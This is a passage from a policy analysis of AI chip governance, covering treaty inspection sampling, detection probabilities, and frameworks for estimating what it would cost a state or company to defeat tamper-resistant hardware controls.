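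*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls shutting down a whole chip too drastic, because not every threat requires a complete halt and a shutdown would also stop other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees. Petrie suggests that later versions of his blocks could authorise particular models or workloads, which would meet part of the objection.

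No one can add the blocks to finished chips, so the design needs the support of companies like Nvidia. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia rejects kill switches in its products outright. Governments could still make the blocks a condition of export.

In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. A red team therefore has no chip with these blocks to attack, but it could make comparable changes to ordinary chips from the same manufacturing process, measure how long they take, and record how many of the chips still work afterwards.

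## Treaty verification and the chance of detection

Treaty proposals often require that inspectors be able to detect tampering, not that tampering be impossible. This is a lower standard than an off-switch has to meet, since an off-switch must work even when the chip's owner is determined to defeat it. Detection is often enough for a treaty between states because its members mainly need to know whether the others are cheating. A state that finds altered chips in another's data centres can impose sanctions or drop its own restrictions, and that prospect may be enough to deter cheating. Ansari compares this standard to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks declared nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it.

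Early enclosures probably won't be secure enough to go uninspected, which is also a practical reason for the lower standard. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips.

A detection target has three main parts: the share of chips the owner has altered, the number that inspectors examine, and the chance that examining an altered chip reveals the change.

### From a sample to a chance of detection

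Let *f* be the altered share of the fleet, *q* the chance that inspecting an altered chip reveals the alteration, and *n* the number of chips inspected. A randomly chosen chip has probability *f* of being altered, so one inspection finds tampering with probability *fq* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *fq*. In a large fleet, setting aside the chips already inspected barely changes *f*, so all *n* inspections find nothing with probability (1 − *fq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This gives:

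chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *fq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a state has altered 10 per cent of its chips and inspections are perfect, inspectors need 29 inspections for at least a 95 per cent chance of catching it. With 28, the chance is 94.8 per cent. The table shows how many inspections they need to reach 95 per cent in other cases.

| Share of chips altered | Inspection always reveals it | Reveals it half the time | Reveals it one time in ten |
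|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

A good approximation is 3 ÷ (*f* × *q*). Halving either the altered share or the quality of the inspection doubles the work.

Fleet size affects how many inspections are needed if the treaty aims to detect tampering with a fixed number of chips, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. The 10,000 chips in Petrie's security goal for off-switches are 10 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, so 29 perfect inspections would probably expose the tampering. In a fleet of 1 million they are 1 per cent, and inspectors would need to examine 299 chips for the same chance of detection.

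The same reasoning applies in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. They calculate that an attacker who slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught. The chance would exceed 99.99 per cent with 10,000 devices, but would be only 0.1 per cent with one. Sampling therefore protects well against an attacker who wants to remove the restrictions on a large number of chips, but gives almost no protection against one who needs only a single compromised device to steal model weights.

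These figures assume that the tests always recognise a compromised device. To save money, Aarne and Petrie would allow the most expensive steps, such as detailed chip imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one in ten sampled devices (an invented figure), and only imaging could reveal the back door, the 63 per cent chance of detection would fall to about 10 per cent.

### Random sampling from a complete inventory

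The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list, and that the owner cannot influence the choice or learn of it early enough to swap the chips.

Inspectors also can't save effort by examining whole racks and counting every chip inside as a separate random draw. Suppose a state has altered 1 per cent of its chips and put them all in 1 per cent of its racks. Examining 288 chips chosen individually at random would give a 94 per cent chance of finding an altered one. Opening four random racks of 72 chips each also covers 288 chips, but gives only a 4 per cent chance, because the inspectors have made four random choices rather than 288.

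A complete list of chips may be harder to get than a random sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that millions of AI-relevant chips already exist and that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to register because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Aarne and Petrie expect a census of existing chips to have very high coverage, since a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of them. But they concede that proving no secret government data centre exists would be very hard, particularly if a government can make companies falsify their records.

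After the census, a government could also take chips off the list by reporting them as lost or broken and moving them to a secret site. This explanation would be plausible only if chips regularly went missing for innocent reasons. If operators of 1 million chips lost track of 1 per cent a year (an invented rate), 10,000 missing chips a year would look normal. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

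They also suggest refusing to renew the operating licences of missing chips. This works if the chips still enforce their licences, but a state that has hidden them has also had time to tamper with them. If the inventory is incomplete, tamper resistance is therefore needed again, because inspectors can't find evidence of tampering on a chip they never see.

### What an inspection can reveal

The value of *q* depends on both the enclosure and the attacker's skill. A state that wants to stay hidden will choose a careful attack, which may leave almost no marks, over a crude one that may leave obvious marks. The target must therefore be based on the value of *q* for the best attack the state could carry out on enough chips to matter.

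A blind trial could measure this. A red team would alter some chips, mix them with untouched ones and give them all to inspectors. If the inspectors found 15 of 20 altered chips, the testers could be reasonably confident that *q* was above 50 per cent for that method of tampering, since a result this good would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if *q* were exactly 50 per cent. They would learn much less about methods the red team hadn't thought of.

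The trial should also count false alarms. If inspectors wrongly judge 1 per cent of untouched chips to be altered, 299 inspections of a fleet with no altered chips have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A treaty needs a more thorough second examination before anyone makes an accusation, and its target should limit false alarms as well as missed tampering.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate the tamper resistance of flexHEGs and of hardware limits on computation as "High", fixed sets as "Medium" and licences in firmware as "Low". The order seems sensible, but their table doesn't specify the attacker or the cost of an attack, so the ratings can't replace a measurement of tamper resistance. The paper also describes flexHEGs as conceptual and not yet available, so their "High" rating is for what the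 finished device is supposed to achieve.

Aarne and Petrie propose several measures that could raise *q*. Devices could log when they were switched on and off, and owners would have to explain any time the devices were off, since someone tampering with a chip may need to power it down. Cameras could watch the installed machines between inspections without revealing what the chips are computing. Two rival blocs could make the enclosures for each other's chips, so that the state with a motive to open an enclosure isn't the one that designed it. They don't give an inspection rate or estimate how often an inspector would notice tampering.

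### How high the chance should be

The 95 per cent figure in the examples is a statistical convention. A treaty needs a chance of detection high enough that cheating is not worth the risk, and that depends on what a state expects to gain by cheating.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of that decision. Two powers have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and they race to develop AI. Winning the race is worth 1.5, while losing it is worth nothing, as is a catastrophe that harms both sides. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, cheating pays only if:

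1.5 × 0.9 × chance of winning > 1

The cheating state therefore needs more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie find it plausible that a flexHEG-based system would detect violations quickly enough to keep its chance of winning below that.

Aarne and Petrie don't convert this threshold into a chance of detection, but doing so takes only two more assumptions. Suppose a cheating state has a 90 per cent chance of winning if nobody notices in time, and 55 per cent if inspectors catch it early. It then has no reason to cheat if the chance of early detection is at least 46 per cent. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the necessary chance rises to 98 per cent. They acknowledge that their model is very sensitive to this value, and nobody can measure how much a government values winning.

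If 10 per cent of chips have been altered and inspections are perfect, six inspections give a 46 per cent chance of detecting tampering, and about 40 give a 98 per cent chance. Cautious treaty negotiators could choose the higher number. Extra inspections are cheap compared with an AI data centre, but they can't make up for a poor inventory or for a form of tampering that inspectors never recognise.

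*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the most capable states have physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars to get around the treaty. Its goal is for verification to raise the cost of a violation by multiple orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The factor of 100 applies to the length of the training run, not to how long a chip resists tampering.

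It can still help to set an inspection target. Suppose a forbidden run would normally use a state's whole fleet for three months, and that training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A state that dared to alter only 1 per cent of its chips would need 25 years, a hundredfold delay. To achieve that delay, inspectors would have to be likely to catch any state that altered more than 1 per cent, which would take 299 perfect inspections, or 598 if inspections missed half of the altered chips they examined. If the run needed only a tenth of the fleet, the limit would fall to 0.1 per cent, and inspectors would need ten times as many inspections.

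The same work rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. Its random inspections are mainly meant to confirm that declared chips are still in their data centres. An inspector checking serial numbers may miss a broken seal, so a treaty can't assume that these inspections will also detect tampering.

### Evidence from several sources

Other evidence can expose a violation even if inspectors don't find the altered chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months. Three layers use hardware: security features inside the AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff,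 and national intelligence work.

Features inside the chips could give the most detailed view of what the chips are doing. But Baker and colleagues think these features pose "severe security challenges", partly because states may not trust each other's suppliers, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. Designers could optimise separate devices for security, and some would work with existing chips, which makes them attractive for a treaty that has to start with the hardware already in data centres.

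Separate devices can also be tampered with. An owner might interfere with a sensor instead of the chip, and the sensor layer needs tamper-proof server enclosures that nobody has yet developed. Baker and colleagues expect both on-chip and separate hardware to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They consider the layers that rely on people the most readily available, but of unclear effectiveness.

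Several weak layers can combine into a strong system. If each of the six layers had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation (an invented figure) and they were independent, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one would expose it. Without the three hardware layers, the chance would be 78 per cent.

This calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful. A small, loyal team might defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, since both depend on a team member revealing the secret. A larger team is harder to keep quiet. If each of 300 specialists had a 1 per cent chance of revealing a programme, the formula for chip inspections would put the chance of exposure at 95 per cent. But fear or patriotism can keep all 300 silent, as may have happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

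### Whether a state could alter thousands of chips

Ansari argues that the right standard of tamper resistance depends on the attacker. His first tier, commercial actors, would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle address. The second tier, well-resourced non-state groups, could also attack selected chips physically. He wants evasion to cost both groups more than compliance. For the third tier, nation-states with specialised laboratories, he asks only that tampering leave evidence that inspectors could find on the chip or in the registry.

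This lower standard for the strongest attacker is reasonable only if states can't secretly remove the controls from a large number of chips. Ansari believes they can't, because physical attacks on individual chips "do not scale" and altering thousands would be economically implausible. He gives no cost estimate and cites no test. Petrie and Aarne, however, include in their threat scenarios a state that assigns thousands of experts to work on thousands or even millions of devices. They have no measured cost either, so both views rest on expert judgement.

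The earlier example assumed a team of 3,000 specialists who cost a state $900 million a year (an invented figure). The table gives a rough estimate of what they could do in a 50-week working year, ignoring failures and the time to develop the attack.

| Specialist time per chip | Chips altered in a year | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 150,000 | $6,000 |
| 15 weeks | 10,000 | $90,000 |
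| One year | 3,000 | $300,000 |

Even at 15 weeks per chip, a state could alter 10,000 chips in a year for less than the billions that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes it might spend. A state that can't buy or make unrestricted chips might accept $90,000 per chip, though this would be absurd for a state that could buy them on the open market for $30,000 each. "Economically implausible" is therefore too strong without a figure for how long each chip takes to alter.

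The answer also depends on the design. Ansari is writing about changes to the chips themselves, and his claim is convincing for a chip with thousands of embedded security blocks, because a single failed change could ruin the chip. It is much less convincing for an enclosure around a rack of 72 accelerators, because a state would have to open only 139 racks to reach 10,000 accelerators. The assembly lines that reportedly rebuilt graphics cards are also weak evidence against his claim.

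Later in their work, Aarne and Petrie come closer to Ansari's view. They expect that if breaking the rules requires laborious tampering with each chip, violations would "in the ideal case" be gradual and limited in scale. But they can't rule out a software or firmware flaw that would let a state compromise a huge number of devices very quickly. A back door added during production, which is Ansari's main worry about states, would have a similar effect. A treaty shouldn't rely on the difficulty of physical tampering unless it also has good defences against both such flaws and back doors.

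The need for secrecy makes large-scale tampering even harder. In a fleet of 1 million chips, 299 inspections would probably detect tampering if 10,000 chips had been altered, but not if only 100 had. Inspections add this difficulty only while the state is trying to hide the tampering.

### When a state stops hiding

An overt adversary can expel the inspectors. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that verification can't physically prevent a violation or force anyone to submit to checks. The IAEA model that Ansari favours has the same limit, because the agency works with the consent of its member states and can't disable a nuclear plant remotely. If the chips only report on their use, a state that leaves the treaty can start a forbidden training run the same day without tampering with them. Even with a detection rate of 100 per cent, the other members would learn nothing they didn't already know.

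To restrain such a state, the hardware has to enforce the rules, and the target again has to specify the cost of freeing each chip and how reliably a tamper response disables it. But building the rules into everyone's chips could leave honest members unable to respond quickly to a violation, because the violator may have spent years preparing a bypass while they have none. Under a treaty based on reports, they could respond at once because their chips would also be unrestricted.

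Suppose the violator can remove the restrictions from 1,000 chips a week and its rival needs six months to develop a bypass (invented figures). The violator would have about 26,000 unrestricted chips before the rival had any. If changing the rules requires every member's signature, the violator could also refuse to sign, which would keep the others' chips restricted.

Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, as long as its checks work. But it could also collapse very suddenly, since every member would have a large stock of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Aarne and Petrie would reconsider if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, but they didn't find that plausible in April 2025.

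A treaty with enforced rules could reduce a violator's head start by letting the other members lift the restrictions without the violator's signature. That would require a procedure for deciding who had broken the treaty, and a majority of members could abuse it by accusing an honest member and lifting the restrictions on their own chips.

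## Methods for estimating what an attack would cost

The number of chips a state could alter in a year depends on how long each one takes, and the examples so far have used invented times. Security engineers have methods for basing such estimates on evidence, but they developed most of these methods for computer networks, smartcards and payment terminals. The methods need adapting to a $30,000 accelerator that its owner can keep and study for years.

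### Attackers with budgets

Whether an attack costs too much depends on the attacker's budget. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five *operational capacity* (OC) levels, each describing a tier of attacker by its staff, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

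| Level | Staff | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal group, industrial spies or an insider |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
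| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top priority |

RAND's budgets understate what the larger operations cost. An OC4 team's $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would barely pay an engineer's salary. The definition also gives the team "vast infrastructure" and help from its state, neither of which is paid for out of the $10 million. Anyone who uses RAND's figure to set a chip-governance target therefore has to specify whether the attacker already owns a laboratory.

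RAND's levels mostly describe outsiders who break into an organisation to copy one set of model weights. A chip owner already has physical access to the chips and may want to unlock 10,000 of them. An authority could keep RAND's figures for staff, time and money, but it would have to add the owner's access, how many chips they can sacrifice and how many they want to unlock.

The scale also has a large gap where many chip owners would fall. The budget is $10 million at OC4 and $1 billion at OC5, so a company willing to spend $100 million on unlocking its chips falls between the two levels. An enclosure that cost $50 million to defeat across a fleet would stop an OC4 operation but not that company. Petrie's attacker, the covert $1 billion project, doesn't fit either level because it has OC5's budget without a state's intelligence services.

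Choosing a tier gives an authority the attacker's side of the comparison. It still needs to know what breaking the device would cost.

### Certificates for features

FIPS 140 seems a natural source for an estimate of attack cost, since governments and banks already rely on it. A laboratory checks a cryptographic module and its documentation against a list of requirements that grows with each of four levels. Roughly, Level 1 requires production-grade parts, and Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 requires the module to erase its keys when someone opens its covers. Level 4 extends this protection to the whole module and requires it to cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages.

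FIPS 140-3 adopts the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC (2024) also publish a standard for testing modules against side-channel and other non-invasive attacks.

Certification assigns a module a security level but doesn't estimate the cost of breaking it. One Level 4 module might cost $500,000 to break and another $5 million (invented figures), but their certificates would look the same. A buyer who learns that a module has a sensor mesh still doesn't know how long a good team would need to get past it.

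FIPS 140 covers modules that protect keys, so a module can meet the standard by erasing them, which isn't enough to enforce an operating licence. An authority could use FIPS 140 as a minimum list of features but would need another method to measure how well those features work.

### Scoring an attack in points

Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying product security, comes closer to estimating what an attack would cost. Evaluators look for ways to break the product and score each attack by how much it requires of the attacker. The higher the easiest attack scores, the better the product's rating.

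*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, contains the scoring table that best fits a sealed accelerator. The table covers products such as hardware security modules. The February 2025 text is labelled a draft that the European Commission had yet to adopt. ENISA now lists the final text of the companion document on smartcards, dated December 2025, as the applicable version.

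Evaluators score six factors:

- *Elapsed time* is mostly hours of actual work.
- *Expertise* runs from laymen to teams of experts in different fields.
- *Knowledge* depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information that the attacker needs.
- *Samples* are the devices the attacker uses up or studies.
- *Equipment* runs from ordinary tools to specially made ones.
- *Window of opportunity* covers how long the attacker needs access to the device while somebody might notice.

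They score each factor twice. The *identification* phase covers finding an attack and showing that it works. The *exploitation* phase covers repeating it on another device, assuming a different person follows step-by-step instructions. The two phases correspond closely to fixed cost and per-device cost.

Suppose a company wants to get through an accelerator's enclosure and run the chip without a licence. It spends eight months developing the attack, using experts in several fields, six test chips, specialised equipment and documents that the manufacturer registers and releases only on request. Each further chip then takes one expert 30 hours. The company works in its own building and expects no inspectors. These details are invented, but the points come from ENISA's table.

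| Factor | Developing the attack | Points | Repeating it on another chip | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Eight months | 5 | 30 hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 5 | One expert | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted documents | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Samples | Six functional chips | 8 | One fully operational chip | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
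| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| **Total** | | **23** | | **14** |

The six test chips earn eight points because a functional sample is worth two, and evaluators multiply this by four for five to ten samples. The two phases add up to 37 points. ENISA rates a device by the strongest kind of attacker it can resist, and a device needs at least 14 points to get a rating.

| Rating | Minimum points |
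|---|---|
| High | 35 |
| Moderate | 25 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 16 |
| Basic | 14 |

If the evaluators can't find an easier attack, the enclosure gets the highest rating.

### Why points aren't dollars or days

The rating does not always reflect the size of a change to the example. If the company had needed four test chips instead of six, a saving of about $60,000, the total would have been 33 and the rating Moderate. But if development had taken three years instead of eight months, the total would still have been 37, because any time over a month scores the same five points.

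Adding the two phases together also hides the difference between developing an attack and repeating it on each chip, which matters most for a fleet. Suppose a second attack needs only four test chips to develop but 200 hours of work on each further chip. It scores four points lower than the first attack for samples and four higher for time, so its total is also 37. If an expert costs $150 an hour (the earlier $300,000 a year spread over 2,000 hours), labour for unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $45 million with the first attack and $300 million with the second.

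The time bands are also too coarse for Petrie's embedded off-switches. ENISA counts only a third of the hours that a machine works unattended. If changing each of 10,000 security blocks takes ten minutes, a machine needs 1,667 hours per chip, which count as 556. At six minutes per change, it needs 1,000 hours, which count as 333. Both totals are well over ENISA's 180-hour working month, so both earn seven points. But a $1 billion project could just afford to unlock 10,000 chips at six minutes per change, so an attack within that budget can get the same score as one that exceeds it.

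The rating also depends on which table is used. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) has a similar table with different points. Under that table, the company's original attack would score 17 for development and 12 for repetition. The total of 29 is only Moderate because, although the table gives more points for expertise, it gives none for using fewer than ten samples. A chip with protection built into its own silicon is arguably closer to the products in ENISA's document, while an accelerator in a sealed box resembles those in the other document.

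Ignoring the first nine samples makes sense for smartcards, which are cheap, but nine AI chips cost $270,000. ENISA's smartcard rules come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which treats an attack as impractical if developing it takes 2,000 samples or more, with a lower limit for products made in small numbers. Under the smartcard rules, an impractical attack counts as High. Two thousand AI chips would cost $60 million, 6 per cent of the budget of Petrie's attacker. A chip could therefore get the top rating even though that attacker could afford to break it.

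The Joint Interpretation Library uses prices to classify equipment. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. But it warns that these are purchase prices and "not the cost of an attack". An attacker might rent a machine for a week, or buy one and spread the price over thousands of chips.

One rule for scoring attacks on smartcards suits chip governance very well. If developing an attack reveals a master key that every card shares, the attack gets no points for the difficulty of repeating it on other cards, because the key already works on them. The same rule would lower the score of an AI chip whose licence depended on one secret stored in every copy.

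These methods have a larger gap in how they score software attacks. ENISA's document on security boxes leaves advice on scoring such attacks to future revisions. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, lists similar problems with the smartcard method, including that it focuses heavily on physical attacks because smartcard software isn't complex. An AI accelerator runs far more firmware than a smartcard, and a firmware flaw may be the cheapest way to unlock a fleet of accelerators.

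Scoring can still be useful if the authority keeps the underlying facts as well as the total score. An evaluator who awards three points for "30 hours" has already recorded the figure needed for a fleet estimate. The authority should ask for the hours, the number of chips ruined and the price of the equipment, and calculate the fleet estimate itself.

### Thresholds for payment terminals

The payment card industry sets separate thresholds for the identification and exploitation phases of an attack. According to the consultancy Grant Thornton, version 5 of the industry's terminal rules requires one class of secure card reader to withstand attack potentials of 26 and 13 for these phases, and other classes to withstand 20 and 10. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) is a later edition of the rules, version 6.1.

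Separate thresholds for developing and repeating an attack prevent a device from passing only because the first attack is hard. Under ENISA's bands, an attack that scored 31 points for development and four for repetition would reach the 35 needed for High, even though an unskilled person might be able to unlock each further chip in under an hour without any equipment. A minimum of 13 points for repetition would exclude that design.

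An authority for AI chips could copy this structure but should set its own thresholds. The card industry chose its thresholds to limit payment fraud, and what a criminal gains by compromising a terminal is very different from what a company gains by unlocking a fleet of accelerators. The points also have the same wide bands described above. A separate minimum in dollars per chip would be easier to compare with the value of an unlocked chip.

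### Timed trials

Testers can also attack a device for a fixed period and see whether they succeed. Under PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in internet-connected devices, a test laboratory spends a set amount of time attacking the component that provides the chip's trusted functions. Fixing the time keeps the price of testing predictable for manufacturers.

How much does a failed attack prove? Suppose, as a simplification, that a team has the same chance of success in every month of work. If success takes *M* person-months on average and the team works for *T* person-months, then:

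chance that the team fails = e<sup>−*T*/*M*</sup>

A team that spends three times the average effort needed for a successful attack still has about a 5 per cent chance of failing. A team that has failed can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the average effort needed is more than a third of what it has spent.

For a new smartcard chip, the Joint Interpretation Library suggests about three person-months of testing. If the testers fail to break the chip, they have shown with 95 per cent confidence that a break takes more than one person-month on average. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. To show by the same method that a break takes more than that on average, testers would need 3,600 person-months of failed attacks, costing $90 million at $300,000 per person per year. A failed trial probably shows less than this calculation implies, because attackers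 learn as they go and a short trial covers only their least productive months.

Evaluators can estimate how long a complete attack would take by extrapolating from measurements of a partial one. The Joint Interpretation Library allows this for smartcards, but not from intuition or a lucky success. For an AI chip with thousands of security blocks, a team could change 100 of them, record the time and the failures, and calculate the figures for the rest.

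Smartcard evaluators sometimes get a head start by using *open samples*, special versions of a chip that run the evaluators' own software or have some protections turned off. They then score the attack twice, once for an attacker without the open sample and once with extra points for the difficulty of obtaining one. In most cases, the lower score counts. The extra points range from zero for a sample that anyone can get to nine for one that never leaves the manufacturer's organisation. The same approach would make trials on AI accelerators much more informative, but it depends on companies like Nvidia supplying the samples.

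A successful attack is more useful than a failed one because it puts an upper limit on the fixed cost. To estimate the per-device cost, a second team should follow the first team's instructions on fresh chips. Suppose it tries 30 chips worth $30,000 each, unlocks 20 and ruins the other 10 (invented figures). That is a loss of $15,000 per unlocked chip, before labour. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 83 per cent, so the loss per unlocked chip could be between about $6,000 and $34,000.

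That range is wide but useful. If an authority needs tampering to cost at least $100,000 per chip, the trial would show that the cost of ruined chips alone would fall short. The trial would use up at most $900,000 worth of hardware, a small fraction of the value of a fleet of 10,000 such chips. The results would be less informative about an attacker with better equipment or more practice, who should ruin fewer chips.

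### Prizes and market prices

A bug bounty invites anyone to search for attacks. The authority chooses a prize, a deadline and rules for what counts as a break. If somebody claims the prize, an attack probably costs less than the prize to develop, though some people take part for reputation or fun and spend more than they could win.

The price of AI accelerators makes an unclaimed prize even weaker evidence of security. Someone who ruined five of them while practising would lose $150,000 before counting labour, so competing for a $100,000 prize would not be worthwhile even for someone confident of winning. Organisers could lend chips to serious entrants. They could also pay for partial results, such as getting past one sensor, which would reveal weaknesses before anyone had a complete attack.

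Market prices seem more direct, since criminals and governments buy ready-made attacks on software. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code through the Chrome browser. It warns that such figures mislead when applied to states, which build up attack tools and reuse them, so one more attack costs them much less than the whole programme. A price of $500,000 might be a fair estimate for a newcomer but far too high for an intelligence agency that already has the tool.

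Sellers can also spread their development costs across buyers. Suppose, for illustration, that a method for unlocking chips costs $20 million to develop and ten smuggling rings will buy it. The seller can break even by charging each ring $2 million. An authority that saw only the price would underestimate the fixed cost by a factor of ten. The $2 million is still the right figure for predicting what a ring would do, because a ring bases its decision on the price it would pay.

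Once locked chips are in circulation, resale prices could give a better measure of attack cost. Suppose smugglers sell locked chips for $5,000 and unlocked ones of the same model for $8,000. Someone is evidently unlocking them for less than about $3,000 each, including each chip's share of the attack's fixed cost. If the difference fell to $500, the attack would be getting cheaper. This evidence would be available only after the mechanism had failed, and it wouldn't reveal a state that unlocks chips for its own use. But an authority could collect it continuously without a laboratory, and it would reflect what real attackers pay.

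### Expert judgement

When nobody can test a device, the only option left is to ask people who know about attacks. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies. Those who commented on a type of attack rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation at each OC level was to carry it out. RAND then showed the experts its tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could debate in person.

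The published scores are rough averages. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND discarded any claim contradicted by known cases. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so they combine motive with ability.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3, the attackers who matter least for chip governance, than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical access or supply chains. Of RAND's 38 types of attack, breaking through physical hardware security is the nearest to what a chip owner would do. But a score for it would not give the cost of the attack or the number of devices the attacker could compromise.

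Experts may also be too optimistic about defences. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. The lack of a published break is therefore weaker evidence that the best existing enclosures are secure, since attackers may have broken them without disclosing it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a similar method with 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part separately. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether attacks were feasible and whether defences would help, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. An attack could therefore score high because many experts thought it possible, even if none thought it easy. The researchers also calculated "gap scores", which compare the attacker's perceived ability with the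 strength of the defence, and used them to adjust their recommended security measures.

An authority that wants to estimate the cost of an attack should ask experts for quantities instead of feasibility scores. It could ask each expert for low, middle and high estimates of how many hours a trained team would need per chip and how many chips the team would ruin. It could also include questions with known answers, such as how long a past attack on a smartcard took, and give more weight to the experts who answer those well. Past smartcard attacks are an imperfect guide to attacks on AI accelerators, but an expert who is badly wrong about smartcards is unlikely to do better on newer hardware.

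Even careful estimates may be too wide to show whether an attacker could afford the attack. Suppose the experts agree only that each chip would take between 8 and 800 hours of work. At $150 an hour, labour for 10,000 chips would cost between $12 million and $1.2 billion. A project with a $1 billion budget could easily afford the lower figure but not the higher one. The authority would still learn what to test, because measuring the time on a few dozen chips would remove most of the uncertainty.

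### Use in chip governance

Writers on chip governance have used parts of these methods. Petrie's $1 billion attacker is the closest to a RAND tier because it has a set budget and a set number of chips to unlock. The state teams in Petrie and Aarne's threat scenarios are at least as large as those at OC4 and OC5, but the scenarios don't give their budgets. CNAS recommends red teams and prizes and cites FIPS 140-3 as a source of standards. The High, Medium and Low ratings from Al Ramiah and colleagues are informal expert judgements.

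Nobody has gone much further in estimating attack costs because evaluators can't time an attack without a working prototype of the device, they have few comparable products to learn from, and manufacturers keep many of the relevant details secret.

A team could still do preliminary work by scoring an imagined attack with ENISA's table, as in the example, to find out which assumptions affect the result most. It could then test those assumptions on ordinary chips or on enclosures without an accelerator inside.

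There seems to be no public study from 2025 or 2026 that measures the cost of defeating a governance mechanism on an AI accelerator. The nearest evidence concerns *confidential computing*, which uses trusted execution environments to hide a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Academic teams have recently reported physical attacks on it using equipment that costs from about $50 to $1,000. The processor vendors' stated threat models exclude such attacks. Equipment at those prices counts as standard under the Joint Interpretation Library's bands. These figures leave out the researchers' labour, which probably cost far more, so they are a poor guide to the fixed cost of an attack. They are more worrying as a guide to the per-device cost, because someone repeating a published attack needs the equipment but not the months of research.
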